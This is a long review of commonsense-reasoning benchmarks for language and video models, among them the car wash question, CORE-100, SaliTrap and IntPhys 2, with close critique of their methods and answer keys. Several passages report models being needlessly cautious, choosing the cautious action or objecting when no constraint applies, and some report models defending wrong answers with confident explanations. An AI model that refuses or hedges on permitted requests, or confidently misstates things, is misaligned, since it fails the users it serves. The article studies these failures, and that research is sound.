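A person who knows why someone grips a barbell can answer many questions about that action. Li and colleagues used this idea to make HellaSwag harder to pass by relying on familiar patterns. They wrote seven new versions of each of 1,600 Chinese and English questions, 11,200 in all. A language model drafted the new versions and people checked them. The barbell question changes as follows.

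| Change | What the model now has to work out | Official answer |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | What she does next, in different words | She lifts the bar over her head |
| Reversal | What happened before she lifted it | She walked up to a barbell and gripped it |
| Cause | Why she lifts it | She is exercising |
| Order | The right order of three shuffled sentences | She approaches, grips, then lifts |
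| New circumstances | What she does after deciding not to lift it | She "swings and lands in her arms" |
| Negation | What she will not do | She "swings and lands in her arms" |
| Missing answer | What she does after postponing her workout | None of the options |

Of the 41 models, all from 2024 or earlier, GPT-4o handled the changes best. It scored 90% on the original questions and 76% on the new versions, while people scored 96% and 97%. The models had little trouble with restatement, cause and order. They did by far the worst on negation, averaging 9%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the models must have favored particular wrong answers. They presumably picked the most likely ending, much as they would have without the word "not".

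Flaws in the test may explain some of the drop, though. In the question where the woman decides not to lift the barbell, the official answer is nonsense, and pulling the barbell forward, which is at least possible, is marked wrong. People score 97%, which suggests that most of the questions are better than this one. But for almost every model, more than half of the loss comes from questions with new circumstances or negation, and the right answer to both kinds is an ending that was wrong in HellaSwag. The true gap between GPT-4o and people is probably smaller than 20 points.

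Prompting also made a large difference. The open models averaged 45% on the new versions when they had to answer directly, and 65% when they first saw three worked examples and reasoned step by step in English. The models must therefore already have had much of the relevant knowledge.

Junias and Pacheco (2026), in *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA*, found the same trouble with negation in more recent models. They took about 5,000 questions from an older benchmark, combined the possible answers in pairs, and had models choose one of four pairs for each question. In one question, Sammy wants to go where the people are. "Local events and social venues" is right because both are plausible, and "local events or empty parks" is right because at least one is. "Neither quiet retreats nor empty parks" is right because both are implausible.

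Gemini 3 Flash scored 82.5 on the "and" questions, 70.1 on "or" and 39.6 on "neither/nor", on a scale close to the percentage correct. Llama 3.3 70B scored 13.4 on "neither/nor", well below what guessing would score. In a separate breakdown, a model judged single answers correctly 79% of the time, so much of the difficulty lay in combining these judgments and rejecting the other options.

The answer key also contains errors. Two people who checked the answers to 250 of the questions found the official answer correct for 89% of the "and" items but only 74% of the "neither/nor" items. In a small trial, people got seven out of ten "neither/nor" questions right. Even a perfect reasoner would presumably disagree with the key fairly often. Yet Flan-T5-base, a small model, scored 89 on these items after training on examples from the benchmark. It had probably learned some of the patterns in the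 model-generated answers, including the mistakes. Errors in the key could explain part of why Gemini scored only 13, but not all of it.

Negation matters to anyone giving instructions because most of the unstated limits on a request are things not to do. A person who wants the kitchen cleaned also wants the helper not to wake the baby or throw out the sourdough starter.

### Having a fact and using it

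Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Consistency of Commonsense in Large Language Models*, tried to measure separately whether a model has a fact and whether it can apply it. Their benchmark, CoCo, contains about 39,000 items built automatically from ATOMIC, a database of everyday causes and effects. For example, a memory question is about what happens to someone who plays football (they feel tired). A comprehension question is about the same effect for sports or tiring events in general. An application question adds a second fact, that tired people want to rest, and the model has to work out what the player will want to do after the game.

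GPT-4o got 80% of the memory questions right, compared with 91% for people. When it had a fact right, it got 87% of the more general versions right. When it had all the facts for an application question, it answered correctly 75% of the time, compared with 93% for people.

That 75% is an average over very different kinds of question. When two facts pointed separately to the same answer, GPT-4o was right 91% of the time. When it had to go from one fact to the next, as with football, tiredness and rest, it was right only 54% of the time, even though it had answered the question about each fact correctly. Knowing the facts did help, since the published figures imply that it got about 36% of these chains right when it had missed at least one fact. Prompting it to recall the relevant knowledge before answering raised the 54% to 60%.

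CoCo's questions are not very natural. One of them is about what someone "wants to do after the effect on PersonX after playing a football game". The memory questions can also have more than one sensible answer. "Feel happy" and "get hurt" are both marked wrong on the football question, though both are common among players. One of the researchers tried 100 of the items and got 87% right. A model's shortfall should therefore be measured against about 90%, not 100%, and some of the facts it seems to lack may be cases where it chose another sensible answer. These problems don't explain the contrast between the two kinds of application question as easily, because that contrast concerns only cases where the model had given the official answer for each fact.

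In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) used a much shorter problem. Alice has four sisters and one brother. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is five, because Alice is his sister too. They changed only the numbers and ran each version 60 times. GPT-4 was right nearly every time when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost never when she had four sisters and one brother. Telling it to think carefully did not remove the difference.

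The control questions narrow down the cause. One was how many girls there are in the family, which has the same answer and also requires counting Alice. Models handled this well, so they could do the arithmetic and knew that Alice was a girl, but they often failed to count her among her brother's sisters. Someone who pictures the family wouldn't find this harder with four sisters than with one. The models often defended their wrong answers with confident explanations. Taking a majority vote over many attempts didn't help, because the same wrong answer tended to recur.

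Nezhurina and colleagues saw similar swings in o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, early models trained to reason at length, on other versions of the problem. Those models are old now, and their scores are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. But the same method can still test any model, by changing something that shouldn't matter and checking whether the answers change.

### Recent tests of easy questions

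Tang's BrainBench, which partly grew out of a popular puzzle about whether to walk or drive to a car wash, has 100 questions covering 20 kinds of mistake. In one, a user whose internet connection is down must choose between googling the troubleshooting steps and calling the provider. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored highest of the eight models, at 80.3%. GPT-4o got 39.7% and the later GPT-5.4 got 70.7%, so newer models have more of whatever ability these questions measure. Extended thinking added only about three points on average, and it lowered scores on some kinds of question.

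Tang also measured the share of questions each model got right on every attempt. This share was 6 to 16 percentage points lower than the model's ordinary accuracy. It was 74% for Opus 4.6 with thinking, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 80%, and 58% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 74%.

The real gap could well be wider. Tang reports ten attempts per question, but the totals of 300 answers per model on 100 questions amount to only three. A model with a 90% chance of getting a question right will get it right three times out of three 73% of the time, but ten times out of ten only 35% of the time. Three attempts would therefore overstate consistency, because they would miss many of the questions that a model usually gets right but occasionally gets wrong. Those occasional mistakes are the most worrying ones for an agent that handles the same kind of request every day.

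BrainBench has no human baseline, so the claim that its questions are trivially easy rests on the designer's judgment. On three of the questions, no model ever gave the right answer. These questions may reveal weaknesses that all the models share, or they may be bad questions. Having a few dozen human volunteers answer them could have settled which.

SimpleBench is a set of multiple-choice questions from 2024 about space, time and social situations. In many of them, distracting details surround the one everyday fact that decides the answer. Nine people averaged 83.7%, while the best model at launch, OpenAI's o1-preview, got 41.7%. A third-party listing in June 2026 put Claude Fable 5 at 81.9%. With only nine people in the comparison, a two-point difference means little, so the leading models have roughly caught up with ordinary people on this test. They did so in less than two years, which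 is a good reason not to assume that any of the older gaps between models and people are permanent.

### Is there one common sense to test?

All these tests are scored with an answer key, on the assumption that sensible people agree on the answers. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) questions this assumption, citing audits of commonsense benchmarks in which up to a quarter of the official answers changed when new people labeled the questions.

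Their alternative has no answer key. It uses 4,407 short statements, rated by 2,046 people recruited online. Each person saw 50 statements and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. For example, 12 of the 21 people who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up" agreed with it, so agreement narrowly counts as the majority view.

A person or model then gets two scores. Consensus is how often their own opinion matches the majority's, and awareness is how often they correctly predict the majority's opinion. The overall score is the geometric mean of the two, √(consensus × awareness). Someone with 90% consensus and 70% awareness would get about 79%. Claude 3 Opus disagreed with the statement about showing up but predicted that most people would agree, which lowered its consensus score and raised its awareness score.

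Nguyen and colleagues gave the same task to 35 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and compared each model with each person on the 50 statements that the person had rated. Twenty-five of the models fell below the human median. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, did better than 64.5% of the people, while Claude 3 Opus did better than only about a third. The comparison slightly favored people, because their own votes helped to decide the majority, but a different calculation that allowed for this gave similar results.

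Almost all the models scored significantly higher on facts and statements about the physical world than on figures of speech and statements about social life. A model that has learned to be careful about facts may lose points by rejecting a saying that most people accept, such as "80% of success is showing up", because no one can know whether it is true. This is a guess, but it fits the example of Claude 3 Opus.

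It might also help explain the odd result that some small, freely available models did as well as the big commercial ones. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model about a sixteenth the size of Falcon-180B, ranked above it and was comparable to GPT-4. Within a family of models, larger ones scored higher, by about 8.6 points for each tenfold increase in size. The differences between families must therefore come from something other than size, most likely their training data and the later training that shapes their answers, but the study doesn't isolate the cause. The scores also had no clear relation to how much users liked a model in side-by-side comparisons.

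In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues treated each model as a whole population. If a model gave "yes" a probability of 90%, they counted this as 90% of an imaginary crowd agreeing. They then scored each statement by how united the crowd was and how well its members predicted one another's views. These scores correlated with the scores from real people at about 0.43 for the best models, but at only 0.13 for GPT-4o. Many models put nearly all the probability on one answer, so their crowds had hardly any dissent. But even real people agree only moderately about which statements are common sense. When the researchers split them into two random halves, the correlation between the halves' scores was only 0.60.

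This disagreement is less damaging to the other tests than it sounds, because much of it is about sayings and opinions. Few people would argue that a trophy can be too small to fit in a suitcase, and an answer key works well enough for physical facts of that kind. It works less well for manners, money, family and other social matters that many requests depend on, because the people who wrote the key may have different habits from the people who use the model.

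## Why do models overlook everyday facts that they know?

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon asked four AI assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away to wash a car. All four recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. A leading language model would presumably agree that it does if a user asked.

The need for the car is a hidden constraint, an unstated fact that rules out an otherwise attractive answer, which here is to walk because the distance is short. CoCo and the puzzle about Alice's sisters had already shown that models can have a fact and fail to apply it. The car wash question shows this in one line, and it led to a series of experiments on when such failures happen and whether anything prevents them.

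### The car wash question

Four answers are weak evidence, so Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models through one service, put the question to 53 of them. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 models said "drive" on the first try. Opper then asked each model ten more times. Five said "drive" every time, 15 did so sometimes, and 33 never did.

Some models gave strange reasons for their answers. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, correctly chose driving on its first try, but argued that driving 50 meters is cleaner than walking because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the ten later runs, it made the same argument but concluded "walk" each time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out that an automatic wash might require driving the car in, but still chose walking.

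A common objection was that people would get the question wrong too. Opper had the firm Rapidata ask 10,000 people the question with the same two options, and 71.5% correctly chose "drive". Only seven of the 53 models did better over ten runs.

The objection is partly right, because some of the people who chose "walk" probably clicked without reading. But random clicking gives the right answer half the time, so 57% of the people would have had to click at random to explain all the mistakes. The wording probably misled many of the others who chose "walk". People rarely ask whether to walk or drive unless both would work, so the question makes walking seem like an option. Still, most people got it right with no time to think, while 33 of the models gave the wrong answer all ten times and wrote out reasons for it.

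A more serious weakness is that one question can't show why a model got it right. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, was one of the five with a perfect record, while the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro got four out of ten right. Flash Lite may have taken the car into account, or it may simply favor driving.

### Testing with the fact removed

Someone who goes to the car wash to buy a gift card can leave the car at home. A model that recommends driving to get the car washed but walking to buy the gift card is responding to the need for the car, while one that recommends driving both times may just be biased toward driving.

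*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CORE-100, a benchmark based on this idea. It has 100 scenarios, each in two versions. A hidden constraint applies in one version, and a small edit removes it in the other. For example, one edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. The model sees each version seven times and chooses between two actions each time.

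Let pA be the rate at which a model chooses the cautious action, such as driving, when the constraint is present, and let pR be the rate when the constraint is absent. Selectivity is the difference between them:

S = pA − pR

A perfect model has a selectivity of 1, and a model that always gives the same answer, whether "drive" or "walk", has a selectivity of 0. GPT-5.4 chose the cautious action in 92% of trials with the constraint and 31% of trials without it, so its selectivity was 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61.

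| | Cautious when the constraint is present (pA) | Cautious when it is absent (pR) | Selectivity (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 |

An ordinary benchmark would report only pA. A fairer figure is the average accuracy on the two versions, ½(pA + 1 − pR). pA exceeds this average by ½[pR − (1 − pA)], which is half the difference between the rate of needless caution and the rate of missed constraints. Ordinary accuracy therefore overstates GPT-5.4's performance by about 11 percentage points. It overstates the performance of all ten models in the study, because all ten were needlessly cautious more often than they missed a constraint. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, so it would rank first on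 an ordinary benchmark, but it ranked fourth in selectivity.

Nine of the ten models were less selective than the human raters, and the tenth, DeepSeek V4 Pro, beat the raters by too little to mean anything. But the human score is probably too high. A scenario entered the benchmark only if at least four of five raters agreed on the right action in each version, and the human score was calculated from those same ratings. This rule guarantees a selectivity of at least 0.6. The raters scored 0.80 on the first 54 scenarios to pass. They scored above 0.93 on the rest, but the researchers had rewritten many of those, and the same pool of raters had seen the earlier drafts. New raters would probably score lower, so several of the models may already be about as selective as people.

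Models missed constraints mainly when something had to be present at the destination, as at the car wash. In these scenarios they chose the cautious action 73% of the time, compared with 92% or more in the others, which involved obstacles such as a closed store or a shop that doesn't offer the service. GPT-5.4 chose it only 47% of the time, and all the constraints it missed were of this kind. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to get new tires for a car, models said "drive" 46% of the time on average. Models may miss these constraints because people often write about closed stores but hardly ever mention taking the car to the tire shop.

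Models showed the same weakness on the team's earlier and broader Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), which has 500 prompts. The 14 models tested averaged 84% on prompts with a hidden constraint, but only 61.5% when something had to be present at the destination. On 19 scenarios written in three versions, accuracy rose from 70% to 84% as the detail suggesting the wrong answer became weaker, for instance when the car wash was 2 miles away instead of 50 meters.

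Needless caution, by contrast, was about equally common for every kind of constraint. Nobody has shown what causes it. The people who rate answers during training may prefer cautious advice, or models may have learned that a question with such an obvious answer is usually a trick. They could have learned this from articles about the famous car wash question, which explain that the right answer is "drive".

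These results are from July 2026, and there don't seem to be any paired results yet for models released since September. The closest evidence is from the agent benchmark *FDE-Gym* (2026), on which three leading models scored 0.28 lower when they had to find a task's constraints for themselves. The figures in the table could soon be out of date, given how quickly models caught up on SimpleBench.

### How the distance competes with the constraint

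Li, Zhang and colleagues also examined how a model combines the short distance with the need for the car. They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because these reveal the exact probability of each possible answer. The researchers varied the distance to the car wash from 10 meters to 100 kilometers and calculated a score at each distance:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

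A positive score means the model prefers walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, which doesn't require a car. If a model treated the need for the car as decisive, its score for the car wash would be negative and unaffected by distance.

None of the models behaved like this. At 10 meters, Qwen3-32B had a score of 8.4 for the coffee shop, which means it favored walking by about 4,400 to 1. For the car wash, the score was 4.9, or about 130 to 1. The need for the car therefore weakened the model's preference for walking, but not nearly enough to reverse it. Both scores fell as the distance grew, and the model first preferred driving at 5 kilometers for the coffee shop and at 2 kilometers for the car wash.

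Five other models followed the same pattern and switched to driving to the car wash at distances between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving to the car wash at every distance, so an ordinary test would have counted it as a success. But its score also fell as the distance grew. It only slightly preferred walking even when the coffee was 10 meters away, so the constraint had to shift its preference only a little to produce the right answer.

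Li, Zhang and colleagues emphasize that the curves for the car wash and the coffee shop have nearly the same shape, with correlations of at least 0.80 for every model. Any two curves that fall with distance will correlate, so this is less striking than it sounds. Some slope in the car wash curve would even be reasonable, since a careful person might allow a small chance that the car is already there. But six models favored walking to the car wash at short distances, several by more than 100 to 1, which is harder to excuse.

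The models also had to answer at once, without any chain of thought, so the curves describe only their immediate answers, which reasoning might correct. For those answers, the curves show convincingly that the constraint is one consideration among several and that a strong enough misleading cue outweighs it.

### Noticing the problem and carrying on

Requests from real users often contain more distractions than a single distance. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 requests for help with something impossible, filled with numbers that make them look like arithmetic problems. In one, the user asks how many trips a worker needs to move 300 kilograms of sand by hand, with at most 8 kilograms per load and a charge of 8 yuan per trip. The only container is a funnel, so the sand would run out of the bottom. In another, a shopper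 plans to pay a supermarket with amusement park tokens.

Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of requests. Eight models avoided it less than 30% of the time. On average, the more numbers a request contained, the worse the models did.

These rates don't show how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues selected the requests for difficulty. They tried each draft on a strong model and kept it only if the model failed. If the model spotted the trap, another model rewrote the request to hide the trap better. The four models that took turns in this process were also among the 12 in the final test, which makes the comparison between models somewhat unfair.

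The scoring is strict too. A model passes only if it points out the problem early and declines to do the calculation. A user might be happy to hear that a funnel won't hold sand but that 38 trips with a bucket would do the job, yet the grader could well count this reply as a failure. The published rates for Claude Opus 4.7 also imply separate categories of answers that add up to about 111%, so the categories must overlap.

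The most useful cases in SaliTrap are those in which a model noticed the problem but went ahead anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44% of all requests, more often than it avoided the trap. Wu and colleagues took these cases from four models and retested them in three ways. They added a hint that something might be impossible, stated that the request contained an impossible premise, or dropped the story and asked only about the fact. With the statement or the direct question, each model answered correctly in more than 90% of the cases. The hint worked about as well for three of the models, but only 60% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6.

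Wu and colleagues conclude that models have the relevant common sense but the wording of the task suppresses it. This is clearly true for these cases, but it was almost certain from the start because the models had already mentioned the problem in their first answers. The recovery rate excludes cases in which a model did the whole calculation without objecting, which made up 31% of Claude Opus 4.7's answers and about 60% of DeepSeek-R1's. In those cases too, the models probably know that sand runs through a funnel, but nobody asked them about it.

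### Looking for the constraint inside the model

Asking a model about a fact shows that it can produce the fact when someone brings it up, but not whether it took the fact into account when answering the original question. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, tried to find out by examining the internal workings of two open-weight models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B.

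Li, Krishnan and Padman first used linear probes. An LLM processes a prompt in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every word, called a hidden state. A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. It guesses one category if the total is above zero and another if it is below. The researchers trained probes to tell prompts with a hidden constraint from prompts without one, using the hidden state at the end of the prompt, then tested them on scenarios not used in training. At the best layer, the probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen and 88% for GPT-OSS, where guessing would give 50%.

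The researchers take this as proof that both models know when the constraint applies. But a probe can use any difference between the two sets of prompts, so the result depends on how well the researchers matched the two sets.

The pairs were probably poorly matched. Li, Krishnan and Padman took their scenarios from HOB and collected their data in May 2026, before the validated pairs of CORE-100 existed, although their set has almost the same name. When the team later checked 100 of HOB's pairs, only four met its standard for minimal pairs, which allows a difference of at most two words in length. The average difference was about ten words. In one car wash pair, the original mentions a road trip, while the rewritten version is about a gift card for a friend's birthday. A probe tested on new scenarios can't succeed just by memorizing details such as the gift card, but it could still use a difference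 in length or style that runs through the whole set.

*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes a similar problem with recipes. A probe was meant to detect whether a model was avoiding a forbidden ingredient, but many dishes would never contain that ingredient anyway, so the probe may have been responding to the dish instead of the constraint. The paper recommends repeating the test in a setting where a computer can determine whether the constraint matters.

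Better pairs would help a great deal, but a probe that distinguishes couches from lamps might still be detecting only that couches are heavy, which wouldn't show that the model has connected the weight to the choice between walking and driving. A probe that worked equally well for couches, closed stores and car washes would be much better evidence, because these cases have little in common except that a constraint applies.

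The second technique, activation patching, tests whether a hidden state affects the answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman gave the model a version of the prompt that stated the constraint explicitly, and saved the hidden state at the last word. They then gave it the original prompt, replaced the hidden state at the same point with the saved one, and let the model continue. They measured how far its preference moved toward the right answer.

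In Qwen, the average preference for the right answer rose by 6.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms of probabilities), from 1.4 to 7.8. In odds, that is a change from about 4 to 1 to about 2,400 to 1. In GPT-OSS, the preference fell by 0.07 nats, which is practically no change.

Patching seems unlikely to have simply copied the answer "drive" from the saved hidden state. If it had, it should also have pushed the model strongly toward driving when the constraint was absent. In Qwen, it moved those answers by only 0.8 nats in the wrong direction.

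The larger problem is that the saved state comes from a prompt that states the constraint, so the experiment shows that Qwen can use the information once given it. It doesn't show what the paper's title says, that Qwen had worked out the constraint from the original prompt and then ignored it.

The result for GPT-OSS is also hard to interpret. Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that the model contains the constraint but that the part that chooses the answer doesn't use it. But GPT-OSS-20B got 94% of the questions right when the prompt stated the constraint and 76.5% when it didn't, so information about the constraint must affect the answer somehow. The patch changed only one hidden state in one layer, and the information may travel elsewhere. They acknowledge that patching several layers might have worked.

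The evidence that models know a fact but don't use it is mostly behavioral. They usually state the fact when asked and usually act on it when the prompt contains it. It is still an open question whether they also represent the fact internally while recommending a walk.

### Does better prompting cure the problem?

If models have the facts, the right instructions might get them to use those facts. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times with each of several prompts. The model never answered the plain question correctly. Adding details about the user, including that the car was in the driveway, raised the success rate to 30%. Telling the model to describe the situation, task, action and result, in that order, raised it to 85% without adding any facts.

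Whether the model answered correctly seems to have depended on how it described the task. In all 17 correct answers it described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in the three wrong ones it described getting the person there. Once the model has written that the car must get to the car wash, the rest of its answer tends to follow. When Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model nearly always corrected itself, though this question gives away most of the answer.

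The order of the steps also mattered. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, gave the same instructions to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly 100 times out of 100. But when the instructions were part of a much longer prompt for an interview-coaching product, the success rate fell to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another. The long prompt included an instruction to lead with specifics, which encouraged the model to give its answer first. One reply began with "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly explained why the car had to be there. The experiment didn't test the question without the instructions, so the perfect score may owe more to the newer model than to the instructions.

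Wu and colleagues also report large gains. Their most effective prompt told the model to check first whether the tools and conditions in the request could do the job. With this prompt, GLM-5.1's rate of avoiding the traps rose from 26% to 57%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13% to 43%. The rate at which GLM-5.1 did the calculation without objecting fell from 27% to almost zero. They conclude that simple prompting largely corrects the failure. The improvement on these requests is real, but that conclusion is too strong, because even the better model still fell into more than 40% of the traps.

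Li, Zhang and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. A prompt that makes a model generally more cautious will improve its score on any test where caution is always right. Every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model that replied "that can't be done" to everything could get a perfect score. Jo's experiments have the same limitation, because the car always needed to be at the car wash. To see whether prompting makes models more selective, researchers also have to test the prompts on requests where the constraint is absent.

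Changing the prompt mostly didn't help on CORE-100. Li, Zhang and colleagues tried three prompts on four models. One told the model to think step by step, another to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and the third to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model clearly improved results, raising DeepSeek-R1's selectivity by just 0.04. Listing the conditions left GPT-5.4's rate of missed constraints almost unchanged and raised its rate of needless caution by 5 percentage points. A further prompt, which told models to imagine that the most prominent thing in the question was missing, raised DeepSeek-R1's rate of needless caution by 31 points.

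Li, Krishnan and Padman had found much greater harm. When they tested four similar prompts on ten models, accuracy fell by 28 to 65 percentage points on questions without the constraint and hardly rose on questions with it. These figures are hard to believe. In a related test with extended thinking, Claude Opus 4.6 supposedly got almost none of the questions without a constraint right, and one of its reported accuracies is below zero, which is impossible. Yet in July it got 82% of such questions right on CORE-100.

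Grading errors may explain the apparent overcaution. Li, Krishnan and Padman used a language model to grade the answers, while a simple program could read the choices on CORE-100. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested a language model as a grader on CORE-100. When its instructions mentioned the constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in the versions where the constraint was absent. It made no mistakes when it had only the question, the correct answer and the model's reply. If Li, Krishnan and Padman's grader made the same error, it would have made many correct answers look overcautious.

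SaliTrap's large gains still conflict with the near absence of gains on CORE-100. Added caution may explain part of the conflict, but it doesn't explain another of the team's results. On HOB, prompting GPT-5.4 to list the conditions raised the share of questions it got right in all ten attempts by 11 percentage points when the constraint was present and 12 when it was absent. If the model had only become more cautious, it would have done worse when the constraint was absent. The prompt doesn't help every model, however. Llama 4 Scout improved only when the constraint was absent and got worse at noticing constraints.

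Answer format could account for much of the difference. HOB let models answer freely, so they could list the conditions before recommending anything, whereas CORE-100 required the choice on the first line. A model that followed this format would have chosen before writing its list, unless it had reasoned privately first, and Jo's second experiment suggests that choosing first can cancel the benefit of listing the conditions. Li, Zhang and colleagues don't attribute the disagreement to any one cause, because the two benchmarks also match and score the questions differently.

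A fairly simple experiment could settle much of this. It would pair each request in SaliTrap with a possible version, such as one with a bucket in place of the funnel, and let the models reason before answering. Suppose GLM-5.1 wrongly objects to 5% of the possible requests without the special prompt. Its selectivity, the rate of correct objections minus the rate of wrong ones, is then 0.26 − 0.05 = 0.21. If the prompt raises correct objections to 57% and wrong ones to 10%, selectivity rises to 0.47, and the model has become better at noticing constraints. But if wrong objections rise to 36%, selectivity is still 0.21, and the model has only become more likely to object, even when the request is possible.

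## Do models understand how physical things behave?

When asked, most models will answer that sand runs out of a funnel. But a helper carrying a tray of glasses also has to notice that one glass is near the edge and expect it to fall if the tray tilts. Developmental psychologists test for such expectations in infants too young to answer questions, and AI researchers have borrowed their method.

### Measuring surprise

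In a violation-of-expectation test, an infant watches one event that is possible and another that is not. If the infant looks longer at the impossible event, psychologists infer that it was unexpected. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, used this approach to test AI systems on four principles that people grasp early in life:

- Permanence: objects go on existing when they are out of sight, so a ball that rolls behind a screen is still there.
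- Immutability: objects keep their shape and structure, so the ball can't come out as a cube.
- Continuity: objects move along unbroken paths, so the ball can't vanish at one end of a table and appear at the other.
- Solidity: two solid objects can't occupy the same space, so the ball can't pass through a brick.

Researchers measure a video model's surprise by its prediction error, because it has no gaze to measure. The model receives part of a video and predicts the next part, and the further the prediction is from what happens, the greater the surprise. Researchers ask language models that accept video whether the events were plausible.

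A busy scene is hard to predict even when nothing impossible happens, so IntPhys 2 compares videos that differ as little as possible. Each scene has four versions. For example, a silver ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick in the way, and either continues straight or changes course. Continuing straight is possible without the brick but impossible with it. A model that always rates straight paths as less surprising will get one pair right and the other wrong, and score 50%, the same as guessing.

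The newest published results, from June 2026, are not far above that. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained probes to tell possible from impossible IntPhys 2 videos using the internal states of several video models. The probes were right between about 55% and 68% of the time, even though they had the advantage of training on labeled examples, which the surprise method doesn't use. Bordes and colleagues' results, in percent correct, also cover IntPhys, an older test with much simpler scenes.

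| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, held-out videos |
|---|---|---|
| Human viewers | – | 92.4 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 56.1 |
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 54.7 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.5 |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4 | 48.8 |

With only 344 held-out videos, guessing could easily score 55%, and the best models barely beat that. The human score somewhat overstates how accurate one person is, because it comes from a majority vote of three viewers. If viewers made their mistakes independently, a single viewer would be right about 83% of the time, which is still far more often than any model in the table.

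V-JEPA's score of 98.3% on the older test is impressive because nobody gave the model any rules about objects. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) describes how it learned. The training hides regions of ordinary videos, and the model predicts an abstract summary of their contents instead of every pixel. This is evidence that a machine can learn permanence and solidity just by watching, without the innate core knowledge that Spelke proposed for people, though it doesn't settle how infants learn them.

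But an expectation that works only in simple scenes isn't much use to a robot in a kitchen. IntPhys 2 has realistic objects, moving cameras and longer periods when an object is out of sight. The prediction models process at most a few dozen frames at a time, and Bordes and colleagues suspect that short memory causes some of the failures. Short memory would be easier to fix than a missing concept of object permanence, but either can make a robot knock over a glass hidden behind a milk carton.

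A model can get a correct score without understanding solidity, for example if a change in the background raises its prediction error on the impossible video. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (November 2026) proposes checking whether the error is concentrated at the place and time of the violation. This is a stricter test, similar to asking a model for its rule as well as its answer.

### Predicting the next five seconds

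A generated video can directly show what a model predicts will happen. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a set of 66 real experiments with solids, fluids, heat, light and magnets. In one, a tennis ball rolls out of a pipe toward a rubber duck. The researchers filmed each experiment from three angles for eight seconds. A model receives either the first three seconds or only the last frame of that clip, usually with a written description, and generates the next five seconds.

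Physics-IQ has no human score because people can't produce a video to compare. Instead, the researchers set the top score by performing every experiment twice. Two real runs never match exactly, so a score of 100 means that the generated video is as close to the first run as the second run was.

Scores have risen quickly. OpenAI's first Sora, from 2024, scored 10.0. In January 2026, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues reported 62.0 in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*. The generator saw the opening seconds of motion, and they used V-JEPA 2 to steer it and to choose among several candidate videos. Starting from a single frame is harder. On that version, Nvidia's Cosmos3-Super scored 43.8, and 48.9 when it could choose among candidates, according to *Cosmos 3* (2026).

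Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, audited the benchmark and found problems in more than half of its 198 test videos. Some descriptions were wrong or left out something essential, such as how fast the tennis ball was rolling. Some recordings contained movement that had nothing to do with the experiment. They corrected these faults and scored each video as follows:

score = ¼ [min(1, S/S′) + min(1, T/T′) + min(1, W/W′) + min(1, E′/E)]

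S is the overlap between the areas where things move in the generated and real videos. T also requires the movement to happen at the same time, W accounts for how much movement there is, and E is the difference between the pixels. Primed symbols are the same quantities for the two real runs. For example, if the generated ball's path overlaps the real one by 0.3, and the two real paths overlap by 0.6, the first term is 0.5.

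With the corrected descriptions, Grok Imagine Video did best of six models, at 34.8. It scored 53 for where things moved but 21 for where and when, so it often picked the right part of the scene and got the timing wrong. That would be a serious mistake for a person catching a falling cup, but T is a harsh measure, because a realistic fall that starts half a second late gets little credit.

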